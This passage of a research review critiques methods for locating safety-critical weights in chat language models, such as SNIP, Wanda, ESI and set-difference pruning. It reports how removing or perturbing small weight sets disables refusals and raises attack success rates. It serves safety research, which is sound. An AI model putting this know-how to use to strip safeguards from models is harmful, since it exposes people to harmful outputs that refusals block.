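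The two selections overlapped by only 0.02% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Refusals must therefore depend on more weights than either method finds, and removing quite different sets of weights can disrupt them. The removal experiment supports the claim that the intact model needs the selected weights to refuse, which is weaker than the claim that safety resides in those weights.

### Comparison with attention-head probes

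Wei and colleagues compared their method with probing, an older way to find where a model represents something. A probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If it can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones using the output of a single attention head, that head carries information about harmfulness.

The group trained a separate linear probe on each of the 1,024 attention heads in the 7B model, using 420 harmful and 420 harmless instructions. On instructions held out from training, the probes for about half of the heads were more than 95% accurate, and even the worst probe reached 78%. In the 13B model, which has 1,600 heads, the worst reached 74%. Probes on heads in the middle blocks were generally more accurate than those on heads near the beginning or end.

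Information about whether a request is harmful is available almost everywhere in the model, so finding it in a head with a probe doesn't show that the head contributes to the decision to refuse. When the group removed the heads with the most accurate probes, the model lost fewer refusals than with the set difference at any given level of benchmark accuracy.

The comparison is still uneven. One head in the 7B model has about two million weights, so removing heads is much less precise than removing individual weights. The heads also cover only the attention layers, and the group did not exclude heads that matter for ordinary tasks. Any of these differences may explain why the probes did worse. A more informative test would be to score heads by their effect on refusals, exclude those that matter for ordinary tasks, and see whether the gap remains.

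The probes may also have had an easy task. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) report in *SORRY-Bench* that every prompt in AdvBench is phrased as a command. The harmless instructions came from a different collection, so some of a probe's accuracy could have come from differences in style.

### More overlap in attention than in MLP layers

To see where safety and utility are most entangled, Wei and colleagues took the top-scoring weights for each in every layer of the 7B model and computed the Jaccard index:

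$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), is the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets that share no weights. Two unrelated sets that each contain a tenth of the weights would have an index of about 0.05, because they would share a few weights by chance.

The overlap was lower in the MLP (feed-forward) layers than in the attention layers. This may be because attention does work that any reply requires, such as collecting information from earlier words, while the MLP layers hold more specialised knowledge. Wei and colleagues suggest something similar and recommend that future probing studies look at MLP layers too. But a low overlap only means that the two rankings differ, not that the MLP layers contribute more to refusals.

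The group also developed ActSVD, a low-rank counterpart that identifies important directions in a layer's output instead of important weights. It removes the directions that matter for refusals but are orthogonal to those that matter for utility. Removing about 2.5% of the directions also made the model answer most harmful requests, and safety and utility again overlapped less in the MLP layers. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) examined directions taken from the changes that safety training makes to the weights of five Llama and Qwen models, but found none that served safety alone.

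### Does sparsity explain why safety is brittle?

Wei and colleagues think that safety is easy to break because it depends on so few weights. They propose that the sparsity of the safety-critical region, which researchers can compute without attacking the model, could serve as a measure of brittleness.

The results are compatible with this idea, but they don't establish it. Orgad and colleagues point to earlier research on "super weights", single weights whose removal can ruin a model's general performance. Ordinary language ability depends on such weights but still survives fine-tuning and odd prompts well, so sparsity alone can't be what makes safety fragile.

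The explanation also needs a link between the selected weights and real attacks. An adversarial suffix changes no weights, and fine-tuning changes many of them slightly. If fine-tuning weakened safety by altering the selected weights, freezing those weights should prevent it, but this gave little protection when Wei and colleagues tested it. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old mechanism. That may well be right, but it would make the size of the old mechanism less important.

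*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) offers a different explanation. It argues that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model trained this way refuses because its reply starts with a refusal, and if anything makes the reply start differently, little else prevents the model from complying. This fits the finding that opening judgements work as well as complete refusals for computing the scores. Both explanations could be true, but this one better explains why a prompt can defeat safety training without changing any weights.

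Wei and colleagues studied two sizes of one model family, which is too few models to establish whether sparsity predicts brittleness. They acknowledge this limitation and explain that few openly available models had strong safety training at the time. Models with other training data or methods might behave differently. To test the proposed measure, researchers would have to compute it for many models and compare it with how easily each model's safety behaviour breaks.

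### What counts as a refusal

The other main limitation is that Wei and colleagues counted refusals using a list of refusal phrases. They acknowledge that standard tests may not cover every definition of harm, but the accuracy of the phrase list is a more immediate problem.

Xie and colleagues, seven of whom also worked on the original study, later compared several automatic methods with human judgements of whether a reply helped with an unsafe request. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0% when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 100% when they always agree. Phrase matching reached 37.3%, GPT-4o 78.9%, and a fine-tuned 7B model 81.0%. The replies came from intact models, and agreement could be lower for pruned models, which are more likely to produce gibberish.

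An ASR close to 1 therefore shows only that the refusal phrases disappeared, and the harmful answers that replaced them may not have been useful. The accuracy above 0.5 makes complete gibberish unlikely, and newer experiments make it less likely still. Orgad and colleagues used models with their refusal weights removed to write the harmful answers they studied, and scored answers on whether they contained specific, relevant help. This would hardly have worked if removing refusals produced only nonsense. Their work also extends the basic finding beyond Llama-2 to newer Llama and Qwen models.

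The choice of requests also limits the result, because the scores describe which weights matter for refusing the kinds of requests in the safety set. Xie and colleagues found that, in ten older collections of unsafe prompts including AdvBench, requests about fraud were more than three times as common as requests about self-harm. Wei and colleagues took their test requests from AdvBench as well, so their study can't show whether the same weights matter for other subjects or for requests phrased as questions.

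### How other researchers adopted the method

In October 2024, Li and Kim's *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* applied the two-data-set design to whole neurons and input channels. Its score multiplies the variance of an activation by the squared size of the weights it feeds. The method subtracts each unit's utility score from its safety score, instead of subtracting one set of units from another. This avoids the sharp cut-off, because a unit's rank depends on how much more it matters for safety than for utility.

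The researchers classed 1.3% of the units in Llama-2-7B-chat and 1.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct as contributing only to safety. Removing these units from the Llama-3 model raised its attack success rate from 2% to 80% with a system prompt and from 29% to 93% without one, while mean accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%. In the Llama-2 model, the attack success rate rose to only 19% with a system prompt but to 84% without one. They classed about 70% of the Llama-2 model's units as contributing to both safety and utility, so most of the units needed for refusals also support the model's other abilities.

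By 2026 researchers were treating both scores as standard tools for finding safety-critical weights. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) describes Wanda as a way to attribute behaviour to weights and, like Wei and colleagues, leaves the prompt's activations out of the score. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) computes both scores on AdvBench prompts and uses them as baselines for a new method.

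In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) set three requirements for a "safety region". First, changing the region should change how the model handles harmful requests. Second, it should leave other abilities alone. Third, different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same region. They note that earlier studies had tested the first two requirements to some extent but not the third. When they tested the third, the regions overlapped only partly, and even less after they subtracted utility weights.

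## What must be true for a high score to mean that a weight serves safety?

A high SNIP or Wanda score on refusals shows only that a formula gave a large number for a weight on some text. To conclude that the weight serves safety, a researcher also has to accept seven premises:

1. The replies used for scoring represent safety, and not just the wording or layout of refusals.
2. The score predicts what happens when the weight becomes zero.
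3. Scores computed for single weights still hold when many weights are removed together.
4. Zero is a fair value to compare with.
5. The utility set covers everything else that the weight does.
6. The weights that refusals can't do without are the weights that produce refusals.
7. The place where a researcher finds a behaviour is also the right place to change it.

### Do the replies represent safety?

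Chat models refuse in a few stock phrases. Developers also wrap every exchange in a chat template, a fixed set of markers that separates the user's message from the reply. A weight can score highly because it helps produce these phrases or process these markers, whatever the request was about.

Chat models work best with the chat template, but Orgad and colleagues found it "substantially more effective" to omit the template when computing scores, both for the target behaviour and for the ordinary tasks they wanted to preserve. They suspect that the template's markers lead the method to select weights that process its structure. Their main target was harmful answers, so the effect on scores for refusals could be larger or smaller.

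The wording of refusals is a harder problem. Subtracting the utility weights should exclude from the selection any weight that serves general phrasing. But Wei and colleagues used a phrase filter to remove safety-related exchanges from their utility set, and the filter probably also removed many harmless replies that contain an apology or the words "I cannot". A weight that mainly helps to write such phrases would then score low on utility and stay in the selection.

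Some evidence also suggests that scoring weights on the text of a refusal is a poor way to find the weights behind the decision to refuse. When Orgad and colleagues applied their signed score to refusals, removing the selected weights did not properly stop the model from refusing. They had more success when they scored harmful answers and removed the weights that most suppressed those answers.

The best support for this premise is how the model behaves on new requests. If pruning removed only a stock phrase, the model would still refuse, using different words. A judge that assesses the reply's content would recognise the refusal, but checking the reply against a list of refusal phrases could miss it and wrongly record a successful attack.

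### Does the score predict the effect of zeroing?

SNIP extends a slope in a straight line, and the slope can be misleading when the model is almost certain to refuse. Suppose that the choice between refusing and complying depends on a margin $m$, and that the probability of refusing is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m}}$$

The loss on a refusal is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of refusing, and its slope with respect to the margin $m$ is $-(1-p)$. At $m = 7$, the model refuses 99.9% of the time and the slope is about −0.0009. Removing a weight that contributes 8 to the margin lowers $m$ to −1 and the probability of refusing to 27%, which raises the loss by 1.31. SNIP's estimate of this increase is $8 \times 0.0009$, or about 0.007.

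A weight that affects only style can easily score higher than the weight that determines whether the model refuses. If the model is equally likely to begin with "I cannot" or "I apologise", the slope for that choice is 0.5. A weight that shifts the choice by 0.1 then scores 0.05, seven times the score of the refusal weight.

Scoring the harmful reply largely avoids this problem. The model gives that reply a probability of 0.0009, so the size of the slope is close to 1. The estimate for the decisive weight is then 8.0, and the true change in loss is 6.7. This may partly explain why Orgad and colleagues had more success with harmful answers than with refusals. Another solution uses the difference between the two replies' log-probabilities as the loss, since that difference is the margin in this example.

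Wanda uses no slope, so it avoids this particular error, but it ignores whether a layer's output affects the margin at all.

A score can misestimate the size of an effect and still rank the weights usefully. In a control experiment on harmful answers, Orgad and colleagues found that removing the next-ranked weights had a smaller effect than removing the highest-ranked ones, and removing random weights of similar size had almost none. This supports the ranking for signed scores on harmful answers, where the slopes are large, but is weaker support for unsigned scores on refusals.

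### Do the scores hold when many weights go at once?

The 3% limit that Wei and colleagues set is almost 200 million weights in the 7B model. B-TAP removes far fewer, but even 0.0005% of an 8-billion-weight model is 40,000 weights, which form about 800 million pairs. Both scores ignore the interaction between the weights in each pair.

Scoring weights one at a time works worst when one weight can back up another. If either of two weights is enough to trigger a refusal, removing just one changes nothing, so even a perfectly accurate single-weight score would be zero for both. Yet removing both would stop the refusal. If the refusal instead needs both weights, each score includes the whole effect, so adding the scores counts it twice.

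The usual experiment partly answers this objection, because researchers remove all the selected weights together and measure the result. That measurement includes every interaction among those weights, so it supports a claim about the set as a whole. It doesn't support the same claim about each weight, because some may do nothing and others may partly cancel each other out. Researchers could test this by restoring the weights in random groups. They could also look for backups by recomputing the scores after each of several small removals, since a backup's score should rise once the weight it backs up is gone.

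### Is zero a fair comparison?

Any ablation compares the model with an altered version, and the result depends on which alteration the researcher chooses. Interpretability researchers usually ablate activations rather than weights, and three methods are common. Zero ablation sets a component's output to zero, mean ablation replaces it with its average, and resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on an unrelated text. Mean and resample ablation usually keep activations closer to what later layers normally receive than zero ablation does.

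Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, compared the three options on attention heads. Part of the difference comes from normalization, a step that divides the activations by their overall size. If removing a head makes the activations smaller, normalization divides by a smaller number and so amplifies everything that remains. Let $\ell$ be the logit of the correct next token, which is its raw score before the model converts scores to probabilities. Let $d$ be the head's direct contribution to that logit, and let $r$ be the old normalization factor divided by the new one. If no later layer reacts, zeroing the head changes the logit by

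$$\Delta \ell = (r - 1)\,\ell - r\,d$$

With a logit of 15, a contribution of 0.2 and a ratio of 1.02, the change is $0.3 - 0.204$, or about +0.1. Removing the head raises the logit even though the head's contribution was positive. Rushing and Nanda observed such increases. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it contributed most, the ratio was above 1 in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. The same argument applies to the variant of normalization that Llama models use.

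These results are for whole heads, and setting to zero may be a better choice for scattered single weights. STADE does the equivalent of mean ablation for a single weight by adding the weight's average contribution back to the output. Leaving out this correction hardly changed perplexity, but perplexity on ordinary text might not show a difference that affects refusals.

For research on safety, the weight's value before safety training might be a more natural comparison than zero. Setting a weight to zero removes everything it does, including what it did before the model learned to refuse, whereas resetting it to its earlier value would remove only what later training added. Even this would not isolate safety completely, because the same training usually also teaches the model to follow instructions.

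A large enough disturbance to the weights will break the model's text, whatever the replacement value. When Wei and colleagues removed a random 10% of the weights of Llama-2-7B-chat, accuracy fell below 0.5 and the model became noticeably less safe. Randomly chosen weights have no special connection to safety, so the loss of safety was a side effect of general damage.

If general damage makes a model write gibberish, a check for refusal phrases finds none, and the damage looks like lost safety. A judge that scores responses for useful harmful content gives the same gibberish a score near zero, so the damage looks like improved safety. Orgad and colleagues used this kind of judge. When they disabled both refusals and harmful answers, the models often responded to harmful requests with incoherent text, so the researchers rated coherence separately, including on answers to trivia questions.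 Such a check is needed to distinguish a model that fails only on harmful requests from one that can no longer write coherently.

### Does the utility set cover everything else?

Subtraction spares a weight only if the weight's other work appears in the utility set. Suppose that a row has four weights, and that the utility set contains few negative sentences. The scores in this invented example are:

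| What the weight helps the model do | Score on refusals | Score on utility set |
|---|---|---|
| Put "not" after words like "can" | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Recognise a harmful request | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| End a sentence | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Do arithmetic | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Suppose a researcher takes the three weights that score highest on refusals and excludes any that are also among the two that score highest on utility. This leaves the two highest-scoring refusal weights, one of which the model needs for negation in any English text. That weight is now classed as safety-critical. If the researcher removes only that weight, the model can no longer write "I cannot help with that" and may write "I can help with that" instead. This response contains none of the phrases used to detect refusals, so it counts as a successful attack. Accuracy on multiple-choice tasks hardly changes, because the model doesn't have to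 write anything. But the damage extends beyond refusals, since the model now also answers that penguins can fly.

A larger utility set helps only if it adds new kinds of text. In preliminary tests, Orgad and colleagues found that using 412 examples of ordinary tasks worked better than using 128, the number Wei's group used. Samples larger than 412 brought no meaningful improvement. All the examples came from Alpaca, so abilities that are rare in Alpaca would have remained poorly protected at any sample size.

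Broad testing after pruning can reveal some of the gaps. The same group tested its models on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, code and instruction following, and found the largest loss in instruction following. On closer inspection, the models had become too cautious and also refused harmless requests for financial advice more often. Tests close to the target behaviour, such as harmless questions on sensitive subjects, are therefore especially useful. Researchers could also test whether the model still refuses requests that are impossible or rest on a false assumption.

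Some weights may serve both safety and other abilities, in which case no utility set can separate the two. Li and colleagues interpret their results as a sign of this entanglement. The degree of entanglement also depends on the model. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a trained model. When the data and the unlearning algorithm were the same, models that stored the unwanted and wanted knowledge more separately lost less of the wanted knowledge. This held for all three algorithms tested. A clean separation in one chat model is therefore weak evidence that the same method will find one in another.

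The premise is too strong if it requires the utility set to cover every ability. A more defensible claim is that a weight matters more for refusals than for any other task the researchers measured.

### Necessary weights and self-repair

If a model stops refusing when certain weights are removed, those weights were necessary for its refusals. Pruning experiments give no reason to think the weights are also sufficient, meaning that they could produce refusals by themselves. Orgad and colleagues make this point about their own method and report that "retaining only them and zeroing the rest collapses the model". They conclude that the full mechanism must also include general language ability and other components that many tasks share.

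The collapse is unsurprising, because no chat model could work with only a few tens of thousands of weights. A more informative test of sufficiency would copy the selected weights from a safety-trained model into the same model before safety training, and check whether it starts to refuse harmful requests. Even if it did, the rest of the model would still perform most of the computation behind those refusals.

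The fact that a model needs certain weights to behave safely is, on its own, weak evidence that safety is located in them. A car needs both its battery and its fuel pump to start, but neither part contains the car's ability to drive. Similarly, removing either of two almost entirely different sets of weights stopped refusals in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. If one set had been a backup for the other, removing either one alone should have had little effect.

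Conversely, a component can matter in the intact model even though removing it changes little, because other parts compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model could cause another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and might be expected to make the network robust to ablation.

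Rushing and Nanda looked for the same effect after ablating single attention heads, using a million tokens of ordinary training text for several of the models. They compared a head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit with the drop in that logit when the head was ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. This self-repair was common in the later layers of several model families. It was usually incomplete, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes more than replaced the head's contribution. Normalization alone may account for about 30% of the self-repair.

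Because of self-repair, an ablation with no effect doesn't show that a weight is irrelevant. SNIP's gradient passes through all the later layers, so its score includes some of their compensation, but only the part proportional to a very small change in the weight. Wanda's score includes none. The evidence for self-repair comes from ablating attention heads and whole layers, so it isn't clear how strongly models compensate for the loss of scattered single weights. Self-repair is less of a problem when an ablation does remove refusals, because they disappeared despite any compensation.

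### Does finding a behaviour show where to change it?

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the best place to change a behaviour is where the model stores it. The experiments used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and 652 facts that it could state correctly, such as the city where a landmark stands.

They located each fact with Causal Tracing, which adds noise to the name of the subject so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations in a few layers at a time and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They changed the fact with ROME, which edits one weight matrix so that the model gives a new, false answer. If a fact's location were a good guide to where to edit it, edits should have worked best at the layers where restoring the activations recovered the most probability.

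Edits were not more successful where the tracing effect was larger. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. In tests of other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it, with four editing methods, the tracing effect never explained more than an extra 3.2% of the variation.

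Hase and colleagues still think Causal Tracing shows where the model carries information, but someone editing the model needs to know where a change will have the desired effect. Editing one layer can override a fact stored in another. They tested only simple facts and edited whole layers, so the result may not apply to refusals or single weights.

A possible explanation was that the tracing method had found the wrong places. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) avoided this uncertainty by choosing in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They randomly selected 10% of the value vectors, each of which contains the output weights of one hidden unit in an MLP layer. They then taught the model facts about fictitious authors, changing only those weights. To remove the facts, they tried changing either the same weights or an equally large random set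 elsewhere.

Knowing the true location made no detectable difference to how well unlearning balanced forgetting and retaining. Across two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of that balance, the smallest of the 16 p-values was 0.31. Lee, Hwang and colleagues also tested three existing methods for locating knowledge in normally trained models, and all three did worse than random selection.

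Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about location in *LACUNA*. They planted personal details of invented people in randomly chosen single weights of two models, one with 1 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They measured how well an unlearning method's changes picked out the weights that held the details, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored only 0.515, although it suppressed the details well. A simple method given the true location scored 0.915.

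The group later fine-tuned the models on other personal data and asked for the deleted details up to 200 times. The method with the true location leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better than the best existing method for phone numbers and driving licences.

The two studies are compatible, because Lee, Hwang and colleagues measured forgetting right after removing the knowledge, while Boglioni and colleagues also tested whether it came back. Changing other weights may hide knowledge as effectively as changing the weights that hold it, but erase it less thoroughly. However, the method that was given the true location also used a different training objective from the other methods, so location may not explain its whole advantage. Both groups also confined knowledge to chosen weights, which ordinary training doesn't do.

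The way a method locates a behaviour may also matter. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) compared methods that trace a model's output with one that targets the layers where the model looks up a fact. They expected edits to the lookup layers to be more robust, because knowledge that remains in the activations could reach the output by another route. SNIP is closer to the output-tracing methods, since it starts from the probability of a particular reply.

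Boglioni and colleagues also warn that agreement between two location methods doesn't show that either is right. SNIP and Wanda scores share two factors, so they would agree to some extent even if both were wrong about safety. No one chooses which weights will produce refusals when training an ordinary chat model, so researchers have no known location to check either score against.

Advice to freeze or retrain certain weights depends on this last premise, but the claim that removing them stops refusals doesn't, because removing them tests that claim directly.

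## Do the scores find weights that matter, and the same ones each time?

A list of safety-critical weights should pass two tests. Disturbing the listed weights should weaken safe behaviour far more than disturbing other weights, and scoring the model again on different harmful requests should give much the same list. Wei and colleagues did not compare their selected weights with random ones, and they drew all their harmful requests from AdvBench. Two papers from 2026 report the experiments they did not run.

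### Adding noise to the highest-scoring weights

In *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, Qi, Wu and colleagues scored every weight on AdvBench requests, then added random noise to the highest-scoring weights instead of removing them. They measured the attack success rate on other collections, including 400 harmful requests from HarmBench. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5, for complete compliance, counted as a successful attack, so gibberish was not counted as one.

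The table shows HarmBench attack success rates, in percent, with noise on 1% of the weights. ESI is the group's own score.

| Model | No noise | Random weights | Wanda | SNIP | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 15.3 | 15.6 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 59.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 16.2 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 42.8 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.0 | 13.4 | 18.1 | 19.2 | 37.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 19.5 | 20.1 | 27.3 | 31.8 | 45.9 |
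| Mixtral-8x7B (experts) | 20.1 | 21.2 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (experts) | 3.2 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 9.8 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B (experts) | 9.1 | 9.4 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, no safety training | 55.1 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 56.0 | 78.5 |

On Llama3-8B, adding noise to random weights raised the rate by 0.3 points, while adding it to the same share of weights chosen by Wanda or SNIP raised it by about 22 points. The scores therefore find weights that influence safety in this model. That influence is concentrated at the top of the ranking. Noise on SNIP's top 0.1% of weights raised the rate to 28.2%, more than half the effect of disturbing the top 1%.

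SNIP had a larger effect than Wanda on all eight models, but often by only a point or two. Differences of that size mean little on a single model. For example, on WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests disguised with jailbreak tactics, adding noise to a random 0.1% of Llama3-70B's weights lowered the attack success rate from 34.2% to 31.5%, presumably by chance.

Both scores had much smaller effects on two Qwen models. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, Wanda added 4.3 points and SNIP 6.6. On Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model without experts, they added 5.1 and 6.2. On Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model from another family, both scores had slightly larger effects than on Llama3-8B. The weak results therefore follow the Qwen family more closely than the architecture, although using experts could also weaken the scores, because each expert processes only some of the calibration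 tokens. Differences in how developers trained these models to refuse might explain the gap between families, but nobody has tested this.

### How ESI differs from SNIP

ESI stands for Expected Safety Impact. Let $S$ be the average probability that a judge model considers the model's replies to harmful requests safe. The score is

$$\text{ESI}_{ij} = \sigma_{ij}\,\left|\frac{\partial S}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|$$

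where $\sigma_{ij}$ is a standard deviation of the weights. SNIP has the same form, with the loss in place of $S$ and the weight's own size in place of $\sigma_{ij}$.

SNIP's loss depends on the exact words of a given refusal, whereas $S$ uses the judge and so depends on whether the model's own reply is safe, however it is worded. No gradient passes through the discrete choice of each token, so Qi and colleagues replace each chosen token with a weighted mixture of all tokens, with most of the weight on one, and feed the mixture to the judge. If the model and the judge have different vocabularies, a matrix connects the tokens they share.

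The choice of judge hardly mattered. On Llama3-8B, the attack success rate was 59.1% with Llama Guard as the judge and 59.3% with GPTFuzz, a different kind of classifier. But using a judge doesn't solve the problem of flat slopes, because when the judge gives a reply a very high probability of being safe, that probability also barely responds to small changes.

The second change concerns the standard deviation of the weights, $\sigma_{ij}$. Qi and colleagues use it to estimate how much a weight typically changes, which they argue varies between layers. A single weight has no standard deviation, so $\sigma_{ij}$ must describe a group of weights. Their emphasis on differences between modules and layers suggests one value per matrix. If so, ESI ranks the weights within a matrix by gradient alone, because they all share the same $\sigma_{ij}$.

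The group did not test the two changes separately, but another of its baselines, Gradient-Mask Tuning (GMT), gives some evidence about their separate effects. GMT ranks weights by the absolute gradient of the ordinary loss, ignoring their size. On Llama3-8B it reached 32.4%, slightly below SNIP. If $\sigma_{ij}$ is constant within each matrix, GMT and ESI differ mainly in the judge, so the judge probably accounts for most of ESI's advantage.

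### Does the noise favour ESI?

Qi and colleagues describe the noise as Gaussian but give no scale for it, and the scale affects which score should win. Suppose the noise on weight $k$ has mean zero and standard deviation $\tau_k$, and let $g_k$ be the gradient of $S$. If the noise on different weights is independent, the first-order change in $S$ has standard deviation

$$\sqrt{\sum_k g_k^2\,\tau_k^2}$$

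If the noise is proportional to the spread of each matrix, so that $\tau_k = \sigma_k$, the expected disturbance is the root of the summed squares of the ESI scores. Selecting the weights with the highest ESI then maximises it by construction. If every weight receives noise of the same scale, the best ranking is by gradient alone, which is close to ESI. A score of SNIP's form would be best only if the noise were proportional to each weight's own size.

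For example, one weight might be 0.1 with a gradient of 1, and another 0.01 with a gradient of 5. Zeroing them changes the objective by about 0.1 and 0.05, so SNIP correctly ranks the first weight higher for removal. But adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each typically changes the objective by 0.02 and 0.1. The second weight then matters five times as much as the first, so SNIP's ranking is wrong for this noise.

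The test therefore probably favours ESI, and it doesn't show that ESI would beat SNIP if researchers set the weights to zero, though using a judge might well still help in such a test. For SNIP and Wanda, the comparison with random weights is more informative than the one with ESI, and setting the weights to zero might show a larger gap.

The linear theory also doesn't fully explain ESI's own result. To first order, noise with mean zero is as likely to make a model safer as less safe. A model that already refuses almost everything can't become much safer, so noise mostly makes it less safe. But the Qwen2.5-14B model without safety training fully complied with 55.1% of requests, so that rate could have moved substantially in either direction. Adding noise to its top ESI weights still raised the rate at all five shares of weights tested, from 0.1% to 5%. The cause is probably curvature or broader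 damage to the model, neither of which ESI estimates.

### What a random control leaves open

Uniformly random weights are a weak control. High-scoring weights tend to be large and to receive strong inputs, so disturbing them may change the model's behaviour on any subject. Qi and colleagues describe no step that spares utility weights, and they report only attack success rates for the disturbed models. Adding noise to the 1% of weights that score highest on ordinary instructions would be a useful additional control. If that also raised the attack success rate by 20 points, the weights would be important but not specific to safety.

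Orgad and colleagues used signed SNIP to select weights for harmful answers and tested them against a stricter control. In each matrix, they sorted the selected weights into 20 bands by size and randomly drew the same number of unselected weights from each band. Removing the random set had almost no effect, so the number of weights, their sizes and the matrices they came from can't explain the effect of removing the selected ones. The researchers deliberately did not match rows and columns, so the control doesn't show whether the score picks out individual weights or mainly identifies influential inputs and outputs.

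On the two Qwen models, removing the top-ranked weights reduced harmful answers much more than removing the next-ranked ones. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the difference was modest, but removing the next-ranked weights did more damage to instruction following.

Many of the weights that Wei and colleagues' method selects may be unnecessary for its effect. Orgad and colleagues applied the method to three models, then looked for the shortest stretch of consecutive blocks in which removing the selected weights worked almost as well as removing all of them. Five to seven blocks, or 11% to 16% of each model, were enough. The exact boundaries are uncertain because they tested many stretches and counted one as successful if its harmfulness score came within 0.05, about one standard error, of the score from removing all the selected weights.

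The blocks lay between the middle third and the upper half of each model. ESI also points to the middle layers of dense models, especially the value matrices, which determine what information attention passes between tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, it points to the experts in late layers.

### Ten sets of harmful requests

Li and colleagues call their three requirements for a safety region reliability, locality and convergent identifiability. The third means that different collections of harmful requests should lead to the same region. To test it, they built ten safety sets, each with 128 request-refusal pairs. One set came from AdvBench, and the other nine were sampled from the most severe harms in PKU-SafeRLHF-QA, a large question-and-answer dataset. They scored the weights of four chat models on each set and measured the intersection over union (IoU) of all ten selections together.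 They then removed the weights that scored high on ordinary instructions and measured the IoU again. The ranges cover cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 9% for the main selections.

| Model | SNIP | SNIP, utility removed | Wanda | Wanda, utility removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0.29–0.42 | 0.17–0.24 | 0.57–0.72 | 0.27–0.35 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0.28–0.42 | 0.15–0.24 | 0.55–0.70 | 0.25–0.33 |
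| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.30–0.42 | 0.20–0.26 | 0.56–0.69 | 0.28–0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.35–0.46 | 0.21–0.26 | 0.57–0.69 | 0.26–0.37 |

For the Llama-2 models, where Li and colleagues give results at every cut-off, agreement was lowest for the smallest selections. On Llama-2-7B-chat, SNIP's overlap was 0.29 for the top 1% and 0.42 for the top 9%. So the ranking is least stable at the top, where safety researchers usually select weights.

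Other methods were no more consistent once utility was subtracted. SafeNeuron, which selects whole rows and columns by how much their removal changes the model's internal values, had an overlap of 0.48 to 0.62 before subtraction and 0.14 to 0.19 after. A method that selects weights in small matrices added during fine-tuning had an overlap of 0.01 to 0.45 before and below 0.1 after. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the results of a fourth method, which looks for a run of consecutive safety layers.

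They conclude that current techniques "fail to reliably identify a stable, dataset-agnostic safety region". That is correct if a stable region must be the same for every data set, but the numbers are also compatible with a large group of weights that the scores select every time.

### What an overlap of 0.29 means

Chance would produce almost no overlap. If two random selections each contain a share $q$ of the weights, their expected IoU is about

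$$\frac{q^2}{2q - q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

For $q = 1\%$ this is 0.5%. For ten random selections of 1%, it would be about $10^{-19}$, so almost certainly no weight would be in all ten, even in a model with billions of weights.

The ten-way IoU also sets limits on how many weights the selections share. Let each selection contain $s$ weights, with $c$ of them common to all ten. Every other selected weight belongs to at least one selection and at most nine, so the size of the union $U$ satisfies

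$$c + \tfrac{10}{9}(s-c) \;\le\; U \;\le\; c + 10(s-c)$$

With an IoU of 0.29, the common core makes up between 31% and 80% of each selection. For SNIP's top 1% on Llama-2-7B-chat, that is between 20 and 52 million weights. With Wanda's IoU of 0.57, the core makes up between 60% and 93%.

At the upper limit, the remaining weights are different in every selection. If a share $f$ of each selection is common to all $n$ of them, then

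$$\text{IoU}_n = \frac{f}{f + n(1-f)}$$

If four fifths of every selection never changes ($f = 0.8$), the overlap (IoU) is 0.67 with two data sets, 0.29 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred, and it keeps falling towards zero. A falling IoU therefore can't show that no stable core exists. A better check would be whether the number of weights common to all selections levels off as researchers add data sets.

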